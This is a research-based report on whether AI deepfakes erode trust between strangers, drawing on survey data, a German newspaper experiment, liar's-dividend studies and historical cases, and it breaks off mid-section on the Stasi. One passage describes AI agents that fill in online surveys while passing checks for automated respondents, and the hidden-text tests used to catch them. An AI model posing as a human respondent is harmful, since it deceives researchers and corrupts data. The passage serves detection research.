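# If AI Fakes Erode Trust Between Strangers: The Likely Effects on Institutions and What Can Take Trust's Place

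## What generalized trust is and how it is measured

Generalized trust is the belief that one can rely on most people, including strangers. Social scientists have measured it since the 1940s, mostly with a single survey question. The answers vary widely between countries. Nearly three quarters of adults in Norway express such trust, compared with one in twenty in Indonesia. Low-trust countries tend to be poorer and worse governed, although economists dispute how much of this is due to low trust. The subject has drawn new attention because AI systems now generate text, pictures, voices and video that pass for real. This material is called synthetic media, and when it imitates a real person or event it is called a deepfake. People who keep encountering convincing fakes might come to doubt strangers in general as well as what they see on a screen. Whether they do is an empirical question, and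 the answer depends partly on what the surveys measure.

### The standard question

The pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann wrote the question in Germany in 1948, according to Lin and Gelfand's *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (2025), and the World Values Survey, which has since covered 120 countries, adopted it in 1981. The interviewer asks whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A country's trust level is the percentage who choose the first answer. Our World in Data's *Agree "Most people can be trusted"* (2025) weights each country's respondents and includes "don't know" answers in the total. If 460 of 1,000 respondents choose trust, 520 choose caution and 20 don't know, the figure is 46%, whereas excluding the 20 would raise it to 47%.

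The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Among the 24 countries in King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023), only Norway (72%), China (64%) and Sweden (63%) have a majority who say most people can be trusted. The share is 46% in the United Kingdom, 37% in the United States, 27% in Italy, 26% in France, 7% in Brazil and Egypt, and 5% in Indonesia and the Philippines.

Small changes in wording change these numbers a lot. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) replaced the cautious answer with a blunter one, that most people "can't be trusted". With that wording, 53% of Indonesians and 45% of Greeks said most people can be trusted, compared with 5% and 8% in the World Values Survey. The two surveys were taken some years apart, but the tenfold gap in Indonesia probably has more to do with the wording, because a person can think most people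 are honest and still be careful in dealing with them. A reported fall in trust is therefore meaningful only if pollsters asked the same question both times.

Generalized trust is one of several kinds of trust. Someone who asks a stranger in a café to watch her laptop shows generalized trust. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbour of ten years shows particularized trust, which extends to people one knows or shares a group with. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as courts and governments. A tenant who sues over a deposit, for example, expects a fair judge, whatever she thinks of landlords. Trust in news, such as the belief that a newspaper's photograph of a flooded street shows that street, is a form of institutional trust that pollsters usually ask about separately. Confidence also varies between public bodies. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not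 feel heard* (2026), 40% of respondents report high or moderately high trust in their national government, while the police and the courts score markedly higher. Most studies of AI fakes ask about news or institutions, so a drop in the trust they measure does not by itself show that trust between strangers has fallen.

### Who "most people" are

Respondents in China and Sweden answer the standard trust question in almost the same way. The World Values Survey also asks how far respondents trust particular groups, and the two countries' answers to those questions differ greatly.

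| Country | Most people can be trusted | Trust people they know personally | Trust people they meet for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 72% | 98% | 68% |
| China | 64% | 88% | 13% |
| Sweden | 63% | 98% | 74% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 98% | 52% |
| Germany | 45% | 94% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 90% | 40% |
| Iran | 15% | 86% | 34% |
| Brazil | 7% | 60% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 5% | 51% | 9% |

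Many respondents in the Chinese row probably take "most people" to mean people they already deal with. Political scientists call the range of people a respondent has in mind the radius of trust. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) estimated this radius for 51 countries by relating answers to the standard question to answers about in-groups, such as family and neighbours, and out-groups, such as foreigners and new acquaintances. In 41 of the countries, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the question works roughly as intended. The radius was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones, and adjusting for it changed some national rankings dramatically.

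The mismatch can also run the other way. Iranians are as ready as Germans to trust someone they have just met, though only a third as many agree with the general statement. China's mismatch is a bigger problem for forecasting the effects of fakes, because its headline figure overstates how much trust in strangers there is to lose.

### Checks against behaviour

Economists have compared survey answers with what people do when money is at stake. In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised in 1995, two anonymous players receive $10 each. The sender passes any part of her money to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver gives back as much as he likes. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects selfishness should send nothing, but real senders are more generous. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin gathered 84 runs of the game from 29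 countries and cite average transfers of 31% of the stake in one study and 76% in another. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

Researchers disagree about whether the survey question tracks trust or trustworthiness. Glaeser and colleagues reported in 2000 that answers correlated with trustworthiness but not with trust; Fehr and colleagues reported the opposite in 2003. Johnson and Mislin (2012), in *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?*, compared countries and found a result closer to Fehr's: survey trust rose with the amounts senders risked in the trust game but was unrelated to the amounts receivers returned. The game is an unreliable measure, though, since differences in how experimenters ran it accounted for about 40% of the variation in amounts sent. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, in *Understanding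 Trust*, offer a way to reconcile the results. A sender's choice depends on both her beliefs about other people and her own preferences, and the survey question mostly measures the beliefs. Those beliefs are the more useful part for studying fakes, because a deepfake could plausibly change what someone expects of strangers but is less likely to change her appetite for risk.

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues ran a larger test in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). They handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 40 countries. The wallets were transparent card cases containing the owner's business cards, a shopping list and a key. Many also held money, usually worth $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social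 Capital?* (2025), Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues compared the results with survey answers. The share of wallets reported to their owners had a correlation of 0.58 with answers to the standard trust question, or 0.69 after correction for measurement error. That share was 9.5 percentage points higher in a country one standard deviation higher in trust. It had no reliable relation to answers to an alternative survey question about whether people have only the best intentions.

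People in high-trust countries are therefore right, to a fair degree, about the strangers around them. This is evidence that the measure works, but it also makes the effects of AI fakes harder to forecast. Trust and honesty tend to rise and fall together across countries, whereas fakes would lower trust without changing how honest people are. Comparisons between countries offer few clean examples where trust is lower but honesty is not.

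Lin and Gelfand object to the concept of generalized trust itself. They argue that goodwill towards unspecified strangers is the form trust takes in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, while people elsewhere make cooperation safe through close and committed relationships, which the standard question does not measure. They pooled five international datasets, three from surveys and two from economic games. Measured trust was higher where institutions were better (a correlation of 0.37) and where culture was more individualistic (also 0.37), and slightly higher in countries culturally closer to the United States (0.16). For the World Values Survey question alone, the correlation with institutional quality was 0.70.

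These figures cannot settle the question, because they would look the same if citizens of well-run states really did trust strangers more. The wallet experiment, which used no questionnaire, suggests that they do to some extent. Low scores seem best read in light of a weaker version of the objection, that people in a low-trust country may cooperate perfectly well, but not with strangers by default.

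### AI agents among the respondents

A newer problem is that AI agents can open a web page and fill in a questionnaire unaided. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that passed the usual checks for careless or automated respondents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for such agents on seven platforms. Their tests included checking typing rhythm and placing instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people cannot see. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. Online, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The suspect respondents also rated the use of AI to complete surveys as more acceptable, by enough to raise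 the Mechanical Turk average well above the in-person one.

A failed test doesn't always indicate a machine, because a person who pastes in text can fail it too. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not opened its detector to outside researchers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser, argue in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey from a link is far easier than maintaining a credible account on a panel that monitors devices and past behaviour. Their point is fair for the better panels, and Zhang's figures for Prolific are consistent with it.

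A survey's exposure to AI-generated answers depends mostly on how people get into the sample. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, consider opt-in panels, which anyone may join, the most vulnerable. Surveys that invite people selected at random are safer, and face-to-face interviews are virtually immune. The main surveys of trust are among the safer ones, but they are moving away from face-to-face interviews. In the last British round of the World Values Survey, which used a random sample, 869 of 3,056 respondents answered online. The European Social Survey, long conducted face to face, is splitting its 2025/26 round between interviews and self-completion and will use only web and paper questionnaires from 2027/28 (European Social Survey, *Data Collection*). An AI agent cannot enrol itself in a random-sample survey, though an invited person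 could have one fill in the questionnaire.

The switch to self-completion also tends to draw in younger and better-educated people. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that in many rich countries young people are less trusting and better-educated people more trusting. A dip in measured European trust around 2028 could therefore come from the change of method, from agents, or from a real loss of trust. Statisticians can use the split round to estimate the effect of the method, but not the effect of agents that arrive later.

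### Why trust should matter to an economy

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972) that virtually "every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust", especially one that takes place over time. One party usually pays, ships or works before the other does. Without trust, the parties must protect themselves, which raises transaction costs. These are the costs, apart from the price, of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal.

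Suppose a café owner finds a used espresso machine online, offered by a stranger in another city. It is worth €1,200 to her and €1,000 to the seller, and they agree on €1,100, so an honest sale leaves each of them €100 better off. If she believes that 98 in 100 sellers are honest, her expected gain from paying in advance is 0.98 × 1,200 − 1,100 = €76, so she pays, with a phone call as the only transaction cost.

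If her estimate falls to 90 in 100 while sellers remain as honest as before, the same calculation gives 0.90 × 1,200 − 1,100 = −€20, so she will not pay a stranger in advance. For €60 she can hire a technician to inspect the machine and an escrow agent to hold the money until it arrives. The sale then goes through, but €60 of the €200 it creates goes to protection. If protection cost more than €200, no price would suit both sides and there would be no sale. Lost sales are hard to count because they produce no invoices.

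In Pew Research Center's 2025 data, the median share of trusting adults is 59% across 16 high-income countries and 27% across nine middle-income ones. This gap is consistent with trust contributing to growth, but also with the reverse, since wealth and reliable courts make it less risky to trust people. Estimates of what trust contributes to growth have to separate the two effects.

### From fakes to institutions

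For synthetic media to harm institutions by way of trust, a chain of claims has to hold:

1. Fakes lower people's trust in the media they see and hear.
2. That distrust spreads from media to strangers.
3. The loss of trust between strangers damages institutions, from contracts and investment to government.
4. Institutional substitutes, such as escrow, guilds or notaries, offset part of the damage at a price of their own.

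The least safe assumption is that distrust of media will spread to strangers. Justino and Samarin (2024), in *Social Cohesion and the Social Contract in Uncertain Times*, found that trust in institutions has declined sharply worldwide, while trends in trust between people have been mixed. People can evidently lose confidence in public bodies without losing it in one another. If distrust of media likewise doesn't spread to strangers, newspapers and broadcasters will bear most of the harm, and people like the café owner will still pay strangers in advance.

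## A German newspaper's experiment: what AI fakes do to trust

Experiments show fairly clearly that AI fakes can lower trust in news, though usually by a small amount. Researchers know much less about whether this distrust extends to strangers, because they have rarely measured it. One of the largest tests took place at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), Germany's biggest newspaper outside the tabloids, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024.

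### The picture quiz

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that the Süddeutsche Zeitung offered its readers between 25 February and 9 March 2025. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper. The newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up, and 17,199 people took part, 94% of them subscribers.

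The researchers split the participants into two groups at random. The treated group saw three pairs of news pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw three pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes looking closely at similar pictures, but only the treated group's task involved thinking about AI.

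Treated readers got 28% of their answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The control group got 88% right. The quiz's difficulty alone probably doesn't explain what followed, since control readers who found their quiz hard trusted the SZ no less than those who found it easy.

Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 6 how problematic it is that anyone can easily create realistic disinformation. The control group averaged about 5.5, and the treated group averaged 0.22 points higher, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Participants also rated their trust in six news sources from 0 to 3, and trust fell in all six.

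| News source | Control group's average (0–3) | Effect of the AI quiz, in points | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

These effects are small. The fall for the SZ is equivalent to 19 in every 1,000 readers marking the paper down by one point and the rest not changing their ratings.

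Campante and colleagues put the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract of their working paper (2025), but at 0.05 in their slides from July 2026. The first figure probably describes the index that combines all six sources, which fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, and the second probably describes the sources taken one at a time, which fell by between 0.04 and 0.07. Combining answers evens out some of the differences between readers, so a fall of the same number of points is larger when measured in standard deviations.

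The researchers also matched about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. Over the three days after the quiz, treated readers' daily visits to the SZ rose by 2.5% relative to the control group's, or roughly one extra visit per reader every nine days. Heavy readers, about a quarter of the group, accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase. From the sixth day, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the quiz, about 3 in 100 treated subscribers had cancelled, compared with 4 in 100 in the control group, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The researchers value the extra retention at €456,000 a year, yet the quiz did not change how much readers said they were willing to pay.

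In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting effect on concern (−0.02 standard deviations) or on trust in any of the six sources. This is weak evidence about trust in the SZ, because that sample rated the paper 2.997 out of 3 on average, so almost nobody was left to show a loss. The result for concern is more informative and suggests that the alarm caused by one quiz wears off within a year, although people who see fakes every week might stay alarmed.

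### Why readers stayed with a paper they trusted less

Treated readers trusted the SZ slightly less but were less likely to cancel it. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and so prefer outlets with less noise in their reports. AI adds noise Δ to an ordinary outlet's reports. A trustworthy outlet can filter out some of this noise, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

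Noise in the model means statistical variance, but a count of misleading pictures illustrates the logic. Suppose 1 in 100 pictures in a newspaper is misleading, compared with 10 in 100 in a free social media feed, and a reader would pay €1 a month for each misleading picture per 100 she avoids. The newspaper is then worth €9 a month more to her than the feed, so she turns down a €12 subscription.

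AI then adds 10 misleading pictures per 100 to the feed. The newspaper's editors catch nine out of every ten fakes, so only one more per 100 gets into the newspaper (α is 0.1). The newspaper now has 2 misleading pictures per 100 and the feed has 20. She is right to trust the newspaper less, since its error rate has doubled. But by reading it instead of the feed, she now avoids 18 misleading pictures per 100, up from 9, so she subscribes.

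If the editors caught none of the fakes, the newspaper would have 11 misleading pictures and the feed 20. The gap would still be 9, and she would still say no. In the researchers' version of this case, demand for good newspapers falls.

A newspaper that checks pictures is a kind of institutional substitute for the reader's own judgment. She can no longer judge a photograph herself, so she pays someone who can. This works only if she believes the editors are good at it, as SZ subscribers do.

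Americans are harder to convince. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 American adults taken in July and August, found that only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 22% thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true. Just 17% would be highly likely to consider something factual if the media had verified it, and 9% if an AI bot had. An American newspaper that ran the same quiz might well lose trust without gaining subscribers, at least among people who aren't already loyal readers.

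Polls like this one cannot show how much of the doubt AI has caused. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026, but AP-NORC attributes recent changes in trust in government information mainly to shifts along party lines.

### Warnings and fakes

Readers who took the SZ quiz knew from the start that some of the pictures were artificial, so taking it was more like being warned about fakes than like coming across one in everyday life. Other experiments have tested warnings and deception separately.

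*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate a news story about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making AI art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four real and four fabricated with AI, and said whether they thought each event had happened.

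The video about fabricated news raised viewers' odds of calling an item fake by 16%. A viewer who would otherwise have called half of the items fake would now call about 54% of them fake. Viewers became more suspicious of true and false items alike, and no better at telling them apart. The art video had no reliable effect.

This result is weaker than it looks. The main analysis appears to treat each person's eight answers as coming from eight different people, which tends to exaggerate certainty. When Tulin and colleagues instead scored each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly. The finding still fits the SZ experiment, in which trust fell for the most careful outlet as well as for TikTok.

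Finding out that one has fallen for a fake also affects trust in media. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) gave 951 Germans real or deepfaked news as audio, video or 360-degree video, and later told those who had received a deepfake that it was fake. Those people then rated media as less credible, whatever the format, while the others did not change their ratings. Even people who had received only real news became less confident in their ability to spot fakes.

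Many people who watch a deepfake are left unsure rather than deceived. When the technology was new, British researchers showed about 2,000 people versions of a faked video in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. About 16% believed Obama had said it, and 33% didn't know. The uncertain viewers then reported less trust in news on social media. Research still usually finds that deepfakes do harm by creating doubt, much of it about things that are true.

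### The liar's dividend

Doubt about true reports helps wrongdoers, who can dismiss real evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real scandal involving one of four former politicians or watched video of it. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false. The reply either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or accused his opponents of a smear.

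When the scandal was reported in text, both replies raised support for the politician, the first by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In one experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw him deny it, and even supporters of the other party became less opposed to him.

Video was much harder to deny. In four tests with video, the politician benefited in only one, with the reply that blamed opponents. A false denial could help the politician by casting doubt on one story, but it generally didn't reduce people's trust in the media as a whole.

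Video may have become easier to deny since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants who read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake rated his or her leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read an apology. Trust in the media again did not change significantly.

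Comparing the lie with an apology overstates the lie's effect, because an apology admits the offence. Schiff and colleagues had compared denials of video with silence. In the German study, only about a sixth of the lie's advantage over the apology came from people thinking the video was manipulated. The rest may largely reflect the damage done by apologising.

Sudan offers evidence from outside the laboratory. It has been at war since April 2023, and trust in the media there was already low. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, found few real deepfakes there but frequent claims that authentic recordings were fake. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti, leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that new footage of him was AI-generated. The fact-checking group Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after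 his supposed death, and 47% either disbelieved the video or were unsure about it.

Some of these claims failed. When the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an embarrassing leaked recording as AI, only 2 of the 105 most-liked replies that Mohamed examined accepted his excuse. Many said the recording had too many inside jokes and overlapping voices for a machine to have made it. That argument is weaker now that AI has improved.

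People also rejected an actual deepfake, in which the head of the army seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. About 82% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust, but only a tenth of the reasons given referred to AI. Attacks on the politics of the person who had posted it were far more common. The sample is tiny, and popular comments on X are a poor guide to what Sudanese people think. Still, the cases suggest that when people cannot check a recording, they judge it by whose side the source is on. This resembles particularized trust, which fakes may change less in a country where people already relied on it.

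### The case that the fears are overblown

Sceptics point out that false news makes up a small part of what most people see. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that AI was unlikely to change this much, even if it made misinformation more plentiful, convincing or personalized. Tulin and colleagues, who summarize the argument, also cite later evidence that AI has increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns.

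Experiments on persuasion largely support the sceptics. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as believable as the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Faked videos hurt politicians' reputations, but the harm had largely faded by the end of the week. Americans who watched a fake Nancy Pelosi video did not come to view the Capitol riot more favourably.

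The claim about quality looks weak now, since attentive newspaper readers in 2025 did barely better than guessing. The claim about persuasion has held up better, but it doesn't address the worry that people will stop believing true things. Barari and colleagues themselves found that participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

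Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, takes that worry furthest. He argues that once fakes are cheap and everywhere, people may reasonably discount all digital evidence, and everyone from courts to shoppers will have to spend more on checking. He calls this extra cost an "epistemic tax". It is a transaction cost, much like the €60 the café owner paid for an inspection and escrow. His paper proposes a mechanism and collects cases but does not estimate the tax. Experiments so far suggest modest losses of trust, though almost all of them measure the effect of a single exposure.

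### Does the distrust reach strangers?

These experiments have so far measured only trust in media or politicians. Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered three kinds of outcome for the SZ trial: beliefs about media and misinformation, interest in subscribing, and browsing and subscription behaviour. None of them was trust in other people. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, in *False failures, real distrust*, tested how a deepfake about failing public infrastructure affected trust in government. There appears to be no published experiment in which people are shown synthetic media and then asked whether most people can be trusted.

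Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play economic games in pairs, including games of trust. Players were less trusting, less fair and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. But they behaved normally when they were unsure whether AI was involved (Petrova 2026, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*). This is mildly reassuring, because a world full of fakes would mostly leave people unsure. However, nobody in these games had just been fooled.

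In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues let players of a trust game send promises written by ChatGPT. They confirmed the older finding that communication makes people more trusting and more trustworthy. Their experiment was about help with wording, which is rather different from deception.

People can lose trust in a particular stranger who they think has used AI. *Social Media Clones* (2025) reports that people are more wary of Airbnb hosts whose profiles they believe AI wrote, a result known as the "replicant effect", and that they trust the sender of an email less when they learn that AI helped write it. A traveller who avoids one such host may still think that most hosts are honest, and her generalized trust would fall only if she began to doubt the others too.

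The effect on trust probably depends on the kind of fake. Most experiments use fakes about politics and public affairs. A false video of a president gives the café owner little reason to doubt the man selling an espresso machine, but a fake seller would give her more. Fraudsters also imitate people their victims know. Ferrara describes a case from early 2024 in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after joining a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues. Such a fraud might first reduce particularized trust, in a familiar face or voice, and affect trust in strangers later or not at all.

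An experiment to settle whether synthetic media reduce generalized trust would be simple to design but would have to be large. If they reduced it by 0.06 standard deviations, as much as the quiz reduced trust in the SZ, the share of Germans who say most people can be trusted would fall by about three percentage points from 45%. Researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. The SZ experiment had more than 8,500 per group, so its researchers could have detected an effect of that size by adding one question.

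If only a quarter of the distrust spilled over to strangers, trust in them would fall by less than one percentage point, and an experiment would need about 70,000 people per group to detect it. A typical survey experiment with a thousand participants would miss either effect. Small losses could also accumulate over years of exposure, which no single session can measure. For now, the best evidence on how much and how fast generalized trust can change comes from countries where it has changed for reasons other than AI fakes.

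## Greece, Denmark and East Germany: how trust falls and rises

Of the 75 economies that Roth (2024) compared in *Trust and Growth*, Greece lost the most generalized trust and Denmark gained the most. The share of Greeks who said most people can be trusted fell from 49.6% in 1985 to 9.9% in 2015, while the Danish share rose from 51.7% in 1980 to 73.9% in 2015. Much of the Greek fall may come from a change of survey, but if the figures are right, a country can lose four fifths of its trust in strangers within 30 years.

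### How much trust Greece lost

Roth, an economist at the University of Hamburg, combined data from seven international survey programmes and interpolated the missing years. His Greek figures come from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and one 1986 Eurobarometer poll. *Αποτυπώσεις και μετατοπίσεις στην κοινωνική & πολιτική εμπιστοσύνη στην Ελλάδα* (Koniordos and Georgiadou, 2025) lists the Greek results from the two values surveys, which asked the same question each time.

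| Year | Most people can be trusted | You need to be very careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| 2008/9 | 20.7% | 74.8% |
| 2017 | 8.4% | 90.6% |
| 2025 | 14.2% | 83.9% |

The figure for 1985 therefore probably rests on the Eurobarometer alone. About 29 points of the 40-point drop come between that poll and the 1999 survey, which a different organization ran with slightly different wording. Some of that fall may be real, but nobody can say how much. The list also has no survey from 2015, so Roth's 9.9% for that year looks like an interpolation.

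The fall of 12.3 percentage points between 2008/9 and 2017 is much better supported, because with samples of 1,500 and 1,200 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points. By 2025 Greece had regained nearly half of the loss.

Even the recovery is hard to interpret. More Greeks now agree that most people can be trusted, but the share who trust people they meet for the first time was 9.7% in both 2017 and 2025. Over the same period, the share who trust their family completely fell from 91.5% to 67.5%.

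### What the debt crisis did

Koniordos and Georgiadou attribute the fall after 2008 to the debt crisis. The timing fits, although trust between people seems to have held up at first. Ervasti, Kouvo and Venetoklis (2018), in *Social and Institutional Trust in Times of Crisis*, compared Greece with 17 other European countries using the European Social Survey. They measured trust between people on a scale from 0 to 10 by averaging answers about whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful. After adjusting for people's circumstances, they found that the Greek score was 0.8 points higher in 2011 than in 2002. Trust in parliament and politicians was 1.2 points lower, and trust in the police and courts was 1.0 point lower.

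The true rise was probably smaller than 0.8, because Ervasti and colleagues also adjusted for satisfaction with democracy, which tends to go with trust in people. If satisfaction had dropped by two points, the adjustment alone would have added almost 0.4 to the apparent rise. They describe trust between people as stable or slightly higher. Either way, it had not collapsed by the summer of 2011, a year after the first bailout.

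Greeks seem to have lost trust in institutions first and in strangers some years later, though the two findings come from different surveys. Years of failing institutions may have eroded trust in strangers, which the initial shock did not do. The recession by itself is a less likely cause. *Growth experiences and trust in government* (2026), which draws on 3.3 million respondents in 166 countries, reports that people who have lived through faster growth trust their governments more, but finds no similar link with trust between people.

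Ervasti and colleagues blame the Greek crisis on poor fiscal policy, followed by a rise in interest rates once investors stopped believing that Greece could repay. A loss of trust between strangers did not set off the crisis, since measured trust was the same in 2008/9 as in 1999. Low trust may have made the country more fragile, and the later fall in trust may have slowed the recovery. Greek data alone cannot show how large these effects were, because trust and the economy were both changing.

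Other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund lent Greece the money to keep the state running, in exchange for deep spending cuts and higher taxes. Families supported people the welfare state no longer could, although pension cuts left grandparents with less to give. Greece thus got by on outside money and particularized trust. A country without willing lenders would have had a harder time.

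### Whether trust moves at all

Some scholars doubt that generalized trust changes much. The political scientist Eric Uslaner regards it as a moral outlook that children learn from their parents, and the economist Christian Bjørnskov has treated national levels as roughly constant. In their favour, countries tend to keep their rankings. National scores in the first two rounds of the World Values Survey, about a decade apart, had a correlation of 0.91. Roth answers that a correlation captures only relative positions, so it would be 1 even if trust fell by ten points everywhere.

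Roth, like Martin Paldam before him, concludes that trust does change over time. He divides the standard deviation of each country's trust levels over time by their average, and calls any result above 10% substantial. By that test, trust changed substantially in 52 of the 75 countries. But low-trust countries pass the test too easily. Brazil's result is 27%, although its trust typically differed from its 7% average by only two percentage points. Norway's result is just 7%, although its trust typically varied by nearly five points.

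Changes in percentage points are a better guide to how fakes might affect trust. Between the first and last years of Roth's data, trust rose by more than ten points in 12 countries and fell by more than ten in seven.

| Country | Period | Change in points | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1985–2015 | −39.7 | −13.2 |
| India | 1990–2015 | −15.7 | −6.3 |
| Dominican Republic | 1995–2015 | −13.6 | −6.8 |
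| Albania | 2005–2015 | −12.4 | −12.4 |
| Guatemala | 1995–2015 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Jordan | 2000–2015 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
| Portugal | 1985–2015 | −10.4 | −3.5 |
| Denmark (largest gain) | 1980–2015 | +22.2 | +6.3 |

Large falls are therefore rare, though this list may miss some of the worst. Roth left out 31 countries that were neither democracies nor market economies, as well as formerly communist countries for the years before 2005.

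*Evolution of Generalized Trust* (Roth, 2025) extends the data to 142 countries and finds that trust between strangers rose in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over the two decades to 2020. It fell elsewhere, especially in Asia and Africa. Social media spread through the OECD in those years without an overall loss of trust, but the data end before realistic AI fakes became common.

### Why Danes came to trust each other more

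Denmark was already rich, democratic and fairly trusting in 1980, so those advantages alone cannot explain why trust rose so much afterwards. The political scientists Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen, whose findings Roth cites to support his own, attribute the rise to more trusting new generations, better education and, above all, better state institutions and Danes' greater confidence in them.

Confidence in the state and trust in strangers could still go together for some other reason, such as a sunny temperament or a good upbringing. Sønderskov and Dinesen therefore used panel surveys, which questioned the same Danes repeatedly over as long as 18 years. Comparing people with their own earlier answers rules out the influence of anything about them that stays fixed. Danes who gained confidence in state institutions also became more trusting of other people, and there was little sign that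 trusting other people raised confidence in institutions. A life change such as losing a job could still affect both kinds of trust at once.

Fair institutions can build trust by making it less risky to deal with strangers. If the café owner knows that a court will get her money back from a dishonest seller, she can risk buying from someone she doesn't yet trust. When the espresso machine arrives as described, she has a reason to expect better of the next seller. *A Blessing and a Curse* (Robbins 2012) describes this mechanism and tests it with data from 74 countries between 1980 and 2009. Trust was higher where the law protected property and contracts better. Other things being equal, it was lower where the state shared power more widely, so democracy itself doesn't seem to build trust.

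### Informers in East Germany

East Germans lived for decades with a doubt much like the one that fakes create, because anyone they knew might secretly be working for the state. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, recruited ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. People knew the network existed but not who belonged to it. Historians describe suspicion between doctors and patients, and even between lovers.

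Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, investigated whether the suspicion outlasted the regime. They counted the active informers in each county during the 1980s. Informers made up 0.38% of residents on average, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties.

Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders, a method called a border-discontinuity design. Berlin decided almost everything centrally, so these counties had the same laws and economic policies, but each Stasi district office chose how densely to spy on its own territory. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, since the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people were already distrustful or rebellious.

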